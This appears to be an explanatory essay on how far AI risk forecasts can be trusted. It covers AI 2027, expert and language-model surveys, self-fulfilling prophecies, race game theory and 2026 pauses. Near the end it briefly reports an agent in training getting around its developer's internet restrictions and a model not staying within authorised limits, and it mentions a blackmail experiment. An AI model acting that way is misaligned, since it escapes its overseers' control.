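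*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* examines five influential claims, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI researchers' optimism in the 1960s. The delays that followed supported much of his criticism. But he also mocked the weak play of chess programs, and then lost a game to one in 1967. His case shows that a critic can be right that researchers are promising too much and still underestimate what they will eventually achieve.

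People who aren't famous can also be overconfident. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For each, they gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges overlapped so little that no result could fall within more than half of them. Enthusiasts and sceptics both gave ranges that were far too narrow, although anyone could have chosen a range from 0 to 100.

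### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is unusually easy to grade because it describes the future month by month. In the story, AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and become superintelligent. In one ending AI kills humanity, and in the other people keep control. The five writers considered 2027 plausible, though none thought it was the most reasonable single guess.

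In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story's predictions for 2025. It concluded that measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and that most of the other predictions had come true on time. At that pace, an event the story places 24 months after publication would happen after about 37. This is a respectable result for such specific predictions, although the project was grading its own predictions and some were easier than others.

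The early grades cannot confirm the later chapters. A model of progress might fit 2025 well and fail afterwards, and critics found a serious problem in one of the curves behind the story's dates. It tracked the length of the tasks that AI can complete, starting at 15 minutes. The first doubling took 4.5 months, and each doubling after that took 10% less time than the one before. An endless series of such doublings fits into a limited period:

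4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches infinitely long tasks in under four years, even if it starts at a billionth of a second instead of 15 minutes. The authors gave this curve only part of the weight, accepted some of the criticism and later replaced the model. Their forecast of rapid progress may still be right, but the first version of this calculation gave it little support.

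Kokotajlo's record goes back to August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, when he published a description of the years to 2026 that anticipated $100 million training runs and American restrictions on selling AI chips to China. People who want to know how quickly AI will improve have good reason to read him. But the persuasion tournament doesn't support treating the success of his short-range forecasts as a reason to trust his estimate of takeover. Neither *AI 2027* nor the 2021 essay has yet put his views on takeover to the test.

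### "Doomsday prophets have always been wrong"

Many people dismiss warnings of extinction by AI because all earlier prophecies of the end failed. The American preacher William Miller persuaded tens of thousands of followers that Christ would return by October 1844. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned of mass starvation. Even his "cheerful" scenario had about half a billion people dying of hunger before the worst ended in the mid-1980s, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts*. Famines in the 1970s and 1980s killed a few million. Ehrlich, an expert on butterflies, had reasoned that human populations would outgrow their food and crash as insect populations do. He did not allow for farmers growing much more food per hectare.

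These cases are a fair warning about confident authors who extend a trend and ignore how people respond, but they are weaker evidence about AI. Miller drew his date from the Bible, so his failure has no bearing on arguments from computer science. People have also sometimes predicted disasters correctly. The Polish banker Jan Bloch argued in the 1890s that a war between the great powers would become a long, ruinous stalemate fought from trenches.

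Another objection to counting failures is that nobody would be alive to record a correct forecast of extinction, so the record would contain only failures whether the danger had been tiny or large. On this view, the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence about the risk. Tegmark and Bostrom found a similar gap in the collider study.

The philosopher John Leslie's firing squad example suggests that this goes too far. Suppose 50 trained marksmen aim at a prisoner and all miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. Similarly, if each of ten past dangers had carried a 20% chance of extinction, humanity would have had only an 11% chance of surviving all ten, so our survival seems to be some evidence that the dangers were smaller. Philosophers disagree about how much weight to give such evidence, because we could only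 ask the question if we had survived.

The objection also applies only to forecasts of extinction. If people lost control of their future to AI, or a catastrophe killed a billion of them, there would still be people to record who had predicted it. The objection therefore doesn't excuse a forecaster who has repeatedly predicted takeovers or mass deaths that did not happen.

Even if past failed forecasts were a fair sample, they would not justify a probability of zero. Suppose people had made 100 serious forecasts of extinction, each with the same chance of coming true, and all had failed. By the statistical rule of three, we could be about 95% confident that the chance is below 3%. That would be strong evidence against near-certain extinction, but it would be compatible with the median estimates of both groups in the tournament.

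### What surveys of experts add

Surveys of AI researchers record opinions about the danger, though journalists often quote them as measurements of it. In the largest, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for the organisation AI Impacts. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

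The survey is good evidence that concern is common among people who work on AI, and that very few of them are close to certain. It is much weaker evidence about the risk itself. Only about 15% of the contacted researchers responded, and most AI researchers have no special knowledge of how societies lose control. A second group of respondents considered extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, although the first question covers this outcome and others. As with the earthquake and the flood in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the more specific description seemed more probable.

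The same researchers' dates for advanced AI also depended heavily on wording. Their median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, but 2116 for full automation of human labour, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). Laws and customs might delay automation after machines become capable of it, but 69 years is a very long delay. A year earlier, the dates had been 2060 and 2164. The later survey was still the most recent large one of its kind when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026.

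In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to work through their disagreement over eight weeks. At the end, the median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group. The groups agreed fairly closely about what would happen by 2030, and none of the short-run questions they identified would have closed much of the gap. However, both groups saw a large chance of a very bad outcome involving AI within the next thousand years, about 40% for the worried and 30% for the sceptical. Much of the dispute was therefore about how quickly the world can change. More surveys would not resolve this, but the project showed where the two groups disagreed more clearly than an average of their forecasts would have.

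In 2025 FRI also began a regular survey of several hundred experts, with many questions about the next few years. Its main advantage is that researchers can keep scoring the same people as AI develops. Until the outcomes of enough of these questions are known, the panel's long-range estimates have no better support than those in other surveys.

### Asking language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied about five times as much. When Kauk asked for the most likely cause, 88% of the models' answers were loss of control over AI.

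The models learned from much of the same text, including news about earlier surveys, so their answers don't amount to 241 new expert opinions. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, researchers or forecasters. If the models are repeating what people have published, their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence.

Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as models simply repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. Longer reasoning hardly changed models' best guesses but raised the upper end of their ranges. More capable models may detect something about AI that weaker ones miss. They may also have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk, or their developers may have trained them to answer more cautiously. Newer models did not give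 higher estimates than older ones, which is some evidence against the idea that growing self-knowledge raises the estimates. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training and asking it again, which would be a much better test.

### Are these probabilities too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor base the title claim of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* on this kind of disagreement. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count similar past cases, but no reference class fits AI extinction. She can calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from a large asteroid using thousands of small impacts and the physics of explosions, but there is no such theory of AI. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement because of her record.

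The persuasion tournament has since supported their doubts about the third way, because the forecasters who were more accurate on short-range questions didn't tend towards any particular view of extinction. It also weakened their claim that, if anyone's estimates deserve weight, it should be the forecasting specialists' and not the AI experts', because the two groups were equally accurate overall.

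Narayanan and Kapoor also give a mathematical reason why track records can't be used to tell who is right about rare events. They compare two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it. The other does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case she reports 1%. For an event with a one-in-a-million chance, she overstates the risk ten-thousandfold, yet this hardly affects her score. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the two differ on only 1% of the questions. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

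These enormous numbers are partly a result of the example's setup. The two forecasters answer different questions, so differences in luck hide the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, and if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, there is only a 5% chance that none of them happens. Researchers could therefore detect people who habitually exaggerate small risks, but they still wouldn't know whether those people also exaggerate the risk from AI.

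The problem of rare events also matters much less for near-certain forecasts. If events that someone calls 99% likely happen only 73% of the time, a few dozen questions would usually be enough to find that out.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an unlimited penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that happens, so someone unsure whether a risk is 0.01% or 1% has a reason to report a figure towards the top of that range. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

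Finally, officials may misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she gave AI doom only a 15% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk of catastrophe.

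A commenter on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would raise it, and governments should also want policies that work well if the danger is high. The objection is a good reply to their advice, though not to their criticism of the risk estimates.

The disagreement between superforecasters and experts also matters more for some decisions than for others. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. On the superforecasters' estimate, it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.038 percentage points, which in a world of 8 billion people is equivalent to saving about 3 million lives. On the experts' estimate, it is equivalent to saving 24 million. A cheap measure is worth adopting on either estimate. For a very costly one, such as a worldwide halt to AI development, the answer might depend on which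 estimate is used, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is most persuasive in such cases. They also warn that such calculations can justify almost anything once people assign an enormous value to all the lives that extinction would prevent.

Sarma and colleagues accept that the field has too few forecasts with known results to check its calibration, but they recommend using forecasts as scenarios. Militaries plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible, would have severe consequences and requires preparation. Governments could plan for a loss of control over AI in the same way. This partly answers the objection, since planners can use a scenario without believing the probability attached to it. But they still have to decide how much to spend on each scenario, which requires at least a rough idea of which are more likely.

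A single probability also doesn't show what a policy would achieve. A minister who hears that there is a 20% chance of disaster can't tell from that number whether any decision of hers would make it 10% or 30%. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, then work out how much a deflection mission would help. As another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out, AI has no such natural baseline, because it exists only through human action and companies already work on controlling their products. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the risk would change under different investments or international agreements.

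## Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a prediction of an asteroid's path, a forecast about AI may lead people to act in ways that change the outcome. When that happens, comparing the forecast with the outcome no longer shows whether the forecaster understood the situation.

### Merton's bank run

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave this problem its best-known name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), which describes an imaginary bank that is healthy in 1932. A false rumour spreads that the bank can't repay its depositors, and they queue to withdraw their money. The queue alarms others, and because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, the bank fails. The rumour became true because people believed it. Merton adds that the prophet will cite the collapse as proof that he was right from the beginning.

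Merton's real examples came from race relations. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they believed Black workers were natural strikebreakers. Many Black workers, shut out of the unions and most other jobs, then took jobs during strikes, which seemed to confirm the unionists' belief. Merton checked his explanation against industries where unions had since admitted Black workers, and found that strikebreaking by Black workers had virtually disappeared. Hoffman's forecast could have worked similarly if it had persuaded more people to deny Black Americans doctors, schools and insurance.

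Technology forecasts can also help fulfil themselves. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies came to treat his prediction as a schedule, partly because each expected its rivals to keep to it. Sarma and colleagues list such feedback as a limitation of AI forecasting. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, warns that superforecasters' predictions could influence officials and markets in the same way.

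Forecasts about AI can also influence what they predict more directly, because language models learn from text, including text that predicts AI will turn against people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on varying amounts of such text. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. This fits Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail experiment. However, the models had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and scoring badly on a test is very different from taking over. Developers can also choose what text they train on, so the result doesn't mean people have to stop publishing warnings.

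### Warnings that prevent what they foretell

In a footnote, Merton calls the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that the predicted event doesn't happen. Popper called a prediction's influence on events the "Oedipus effect", a term that *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) treats as another name for the self-fulfilling prophecy. In the Greek myth, Oedipus's father abandons him because of a prophecy, which causes it to come true.

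Suppose a dam has an 80% chance of bursting if nobody acts. The higher the risk an engineer announces, the more repairs people make, and each 10 points in her forecast cut the danger by 7.5 points. If she announces 80%, the danger falls to 20%. The dam will probably hold, and she will get a Brier score of 0.64, as if she had been badly wrong. If she announces 20%, the danger is 65%. Only one forecast is still accurate after people have reacted to it:

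p = 0.80 − 0.75p

p = 0.80 / 1.75 ≈ 0.46

An engineer who cared only about matching the danger that remained would announce 46%, though announcing 80% would make the dam safer.

Two different forecasts about the same bank can both be accurate if depositors react to them. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if depositors stay calm and a 90% chance if they panic. An economist who announces 2% keeps them calm, and one who announces 90% starts a run. Over many such banks, both economists would be perfectly calibrated, and their scores wouldn't show which of them understood the banks' finances.

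Forecasters can reduce this problem by giving separate probabilities for the outcome if people respond to the warning and if they don't. Only the probability whose condition is met can be scored, so evidence about the other has to come from similar cases in which people acted differently.

### The year-2000 problem

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Experts warned that banks, hospitals and power stations might fail on 1 January 2000. By common estimates, governments and companies spent at least $300 billion on repairs. Some faults still appeared. A hospital computer in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, but no country lost its power grid or banking system.

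Many of the engineers who did the work see this as a successful warning. Sceptics reply that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less and also had few problems, as did many small firms that did nothing. Defenders of the repairs answer that these countries relied less on old software, often used programs that American suppliers had already corrected, and could fix minor faults as they appeared.

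The quiet New Year of 2000 is weak evidence about whether the Y2K danger was severe or exaggerated. If the danger was severe but engineers had repaired most of the faults, the chance of a quiet night might have been 90%. If the danger was exaggerated, it might have been 99%. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.1 in favour of exaggeration. Quiet in places that had made few repairs is stronger evidence. If that was 30% likely given a severe danger and 95% likely given an exaggerated one, the ratio is about 3. The faults were certainly real, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward and watch it fail. Much of the repair work was probably necessary, but the predictions of general collapse were probably exaggerated.

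If the world reaches 2040 without an AI takeover, pessimists will credit safety research and regulation, and sceptics will say there was never any danger. People had the same argument about the Y2K bug, but this one will be harder to settle. Engineers could test a computer for the Y2K bug by setting its clock forward, and nobody can test a superintelligence that way. A takeover that began at one careless company would also affect everybody, including the companies that had been careful. The best available comparison may be between smaller incidents at companies that took many precautions and at companies that took few.

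### Scoring "if anyone builds it"

A conditional forecast works like a bet that both sides cancel if the condition isn't met. Take the forecaster who thinks takeover is 95% likely if someone builds superintelligence, and puts the chance of that at 40%. She is offered a ticket that pays $1 if someone builds it and AI takes over, and nothing if someone builds it and AI doesn't. If nobody builds it by the deadline, she gets her money back. Her fair price, x, is:

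x = 1 × 0.38 + 0 × 0.02 + x × 0.60

x = 0.38 / 0.40 = 0.95

The price equals her conditional probability, however likely she thinks it is that someone will build superintelligence. The same rule applies to scoring. If someone builds superintelligence, her Brier score is 0.0025 if AI takes over and 0.9025 if it doesn't. If nobody does, she gets no score.

Humanity's survival under a successful ban on superintelligence therefore wouldn't prove Yudkowsky and Soares right or wrong. Their forecast also covers only superintelligence built with present methods, so it wouldn't apply to one built in a completely different way. Unless they say in advance which methods count, they could use this condition to dismiss any result that contradicts the forecast.

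A conditional forecast also depends on why its condition comes true. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the Future of Life Institute published a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. If governments adopted such a ban and lifted it only on those terms, any superintelligence built afterwards would probably be much safer than one built in a race. A forecaster could consistently give takeover a 90% chance in a race and 10% after such a ban, so "if anyone builds it" may be too vague a condition.

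Forecasters can also build a track record on conditional claims by making smaller ones whose conditions are often met. For example, they could predict how many serious break-ins will follow within six months if a company gives its AI agents unrestricted internet access.

### The argument from competition and profit

The conditional forecast becomes a prediction of doom only if the forecaster adds that someone will build superintelligence. Many people say this will happen whatever anyone does. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces such thinking back to the historian Henry Adams. In the 1900s he extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction and expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, declared in 1983 that a radical, technology-driven break in human history was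 inevitable. Ten years later he added that superintelligent machines would give their owners such an advantage that people would do anything to have them first.

The argument from profit is similar. Growiec and Prettner argue that a hugely valuable opportunity can't stay unused for long, because someone will take it. They are discussing whether people will hand decisions over to AI, but the same reasoning applies to building it. Companies have already committed enormous sums, and Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on AI.

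Countries may feel the same pressure. Critics of a moratorium say that each country would gain by breaking it, even if all would be better off keeping it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to argue that under some conditions a moratorium is in a country's own interest. A simplified version of the argument, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen. A country gains 10 if it builds superintelligence first and loses 5 if a rival does. If both try, each has an even chance of being first. Whoever builds it, there is a probability d of a disaster in which each country loses 100.

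| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0 | −5 − 100d |
| Country builds | 10 − 100d | 2.5 − 100d |

If d is 5%, each country does better by building, whether or not its rival builds. Both therefore build and end up with −2.5 each, although they would each have had 0 if both had held back. If d is 20%, a country that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too, because building alone is worth −10. But if it expects its rival to build, it will also build, because −17.5 is better than the −25 it would get by holding back.

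At a 20% risk, the decision therefore depends on q, the probability that the rival builds. Holding back is worth −25q on average, and building is worth −10 − 7.5q. The country should hold back if q is below 10/17.5, or about 57%. If each country's leaders are convinced that the other will build, both will build. Merton described a similar case, in which two nations believe that war is inevitable and arm themselves until it comes.

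In the model, both governments estimate the risk correctly. If one government instead thinks the risk is 1%, it will build regardless, and the other will have good reason to follow. Even leaders who agree about the danger may be unable to check whether the other side is keeping its promise.

### Technologies that people held back

AI Impacts, which ran the large survey of AI researchers, has looked for evidence against inevitability. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but didn't pursue it because they were concerned about harm to others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three case studies by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. The values below come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* and are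 very rough.

| Technology | Estimated value | What held it back | Why AI may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments | Research was at an early stage, whereas many people have already built careers in AI |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Accidents, public opposition and expensive safety rules | Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant, but a data centre training AI looks like any other |
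| Infecting volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines sooner | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Medical ethics and review boards | Vaccine makers might not have gained much, whereas AI companies expect large profits |

Korzekwa's biggest doubt about these cases is that most of the benefit might have gone to the public, in which case no company or government may have been strongly tempted. He also thinks some of the restraint was unwise, and calls public support for current nuclear safety rules gravely mistaken. Restraint can also be fragile. After a prominent climate scientist broke the taboo on planetary cooling in 2006, the number of papers about it rose more than twentyfold within two years.

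*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning and genetic modification. A scientist in China went to prison for editing the genes of babies. Grace also argues that economic incentives are weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. If developers came to believe that a superintelligence would probably kill them too, they would have no reason to want it.

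These lists can't provide a base rate, because they come from searches for cases of restraint. People's impression of history is biased in the opposite direction, because they remember technologies that exist more readily than those that were never built. States have undertaken or considered more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them.

Even so, nine countries have nuclear weapons. Partial restraint still made the world safer, because the danger grows with the number of countries and warheads. Korzekwa points out that a single superintelligent system might threaten everyone, so a ban that worked as well as the rules on nuclear power could still fail. But nobody has invented superintelligence yet, and AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping an existing one from spreading.

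The history therefore supports "likely under present incentives" much better than "inevitable". The difference matters even to someone who expects superintelligence to arrive eventually. If the chance that someone builds it is 10% a year, the cumulative chance is 65% after ten years and over 99% after fifty. If laws and treaties reduce the annual chance to 3%, the cumulative chance is 26% after ten years and 78% after fifty. Superintelligence probably arrives within fifty years in both cases, but in the second, people are likely to have much longer to work on alignment. Grace complains that people often treat any delay short of forever as worthless.

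### Pauses and resistance in 2026

Some events in 2026 fit the argument from competition. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat, though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. CBS News reported that President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The accord that he and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary.

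But OpenAI did stop some of its work. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. In September, an agent in training got around the company's internet restrictions. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering the training of its most capable models. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

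The August pause is weak evidence of restraint, because it was short and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Shelving a finished model is stronger evidence, since it probably cost OpenAI sales while its rivals carried on, including Google, which announced a new frontier model on 30 September. But a company that can't control its product has selfish reasons not to sell it, so shelving the model doesn't show that OpenAI would give up one it could control.

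In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators on its own, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to do the same. Coordinating the pace would slow development more, but rivals would have to agree, as in the game with a 20% risk. Later in September the United States and China agreed to hold talks about AI, and Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

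The dispute continued on 5 October, when the New York City Council heard from witnesses from AI companies and former employees at a hearing on AI risks, according to the television station KSAT. A week later in Seoul, LeCun argued against calls to slow development. The year's events refute the claim that competition never lets a company stop, but they don't show that restraint can last. The best evidence for that would be an agreement that held even when one side could gain by breaking it.

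### Racing, resignation and truth

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and the work of AI Impacts treat restraint as a choice, but politicians have sometimes ruled it out. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. An Nvidia executive told senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." As a senator, he had some influence over whether Congress would act, so he was partly predicting his own behaviour.

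The study concludes that belief in inevitability kept Blumenthal from considering rules to slow AI down. Transcripts can't show what he would have done without that belief, and in 2023 he proposed that developers of advanced AI should need a licence. The study also reports that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable while warning that strict rules might stall it. Both claims could be true if strict American rules only moved development abroad, but the witnesses would then need evidence that other countries would continue developing AI.

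Someone who believes that superintelligence is inevitable may decide to build it before a worse rival does. Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Other believers may stop trying to influence the outcome, or may welcome it, as Sutton encourages people to do. Berlin complained that talk of inevitability lets people blame impersonal forces for their own decisions. His complaint applies equally to company directors who race to build superintelligence and officials who do nothing.

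Even if superintelligence were inevitable, that wouldn't justify resignation, because people could still affect when it arrives and how safe it is. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports serious efforts to limit what AI can do but disagrees with campaigners who would largely abandon technical safety research in favour of such limits.

Believers can reply that a claim's harmful effects don't make it false. A doctor's diagnosis may be correct even if it makes the patient give up. This reply is sound for most claims about what a superintelligence would do once it existed, except where those claims affect AI training. It is weaker for the claim that someone will build one, because the beliefs of directors and ministers help determine whether that happens. If widespread belief in inevitability raised the chance from 60% to 90%, believers would be right to say 90% but wrong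 to add that it will happen whatever anyone does.

A confident, reassuring forecast can also become less accurate because people believe it. If companies accepted Huang's 0% forecast and stopped testing their models for dangerous behaviour, the risk would rise.
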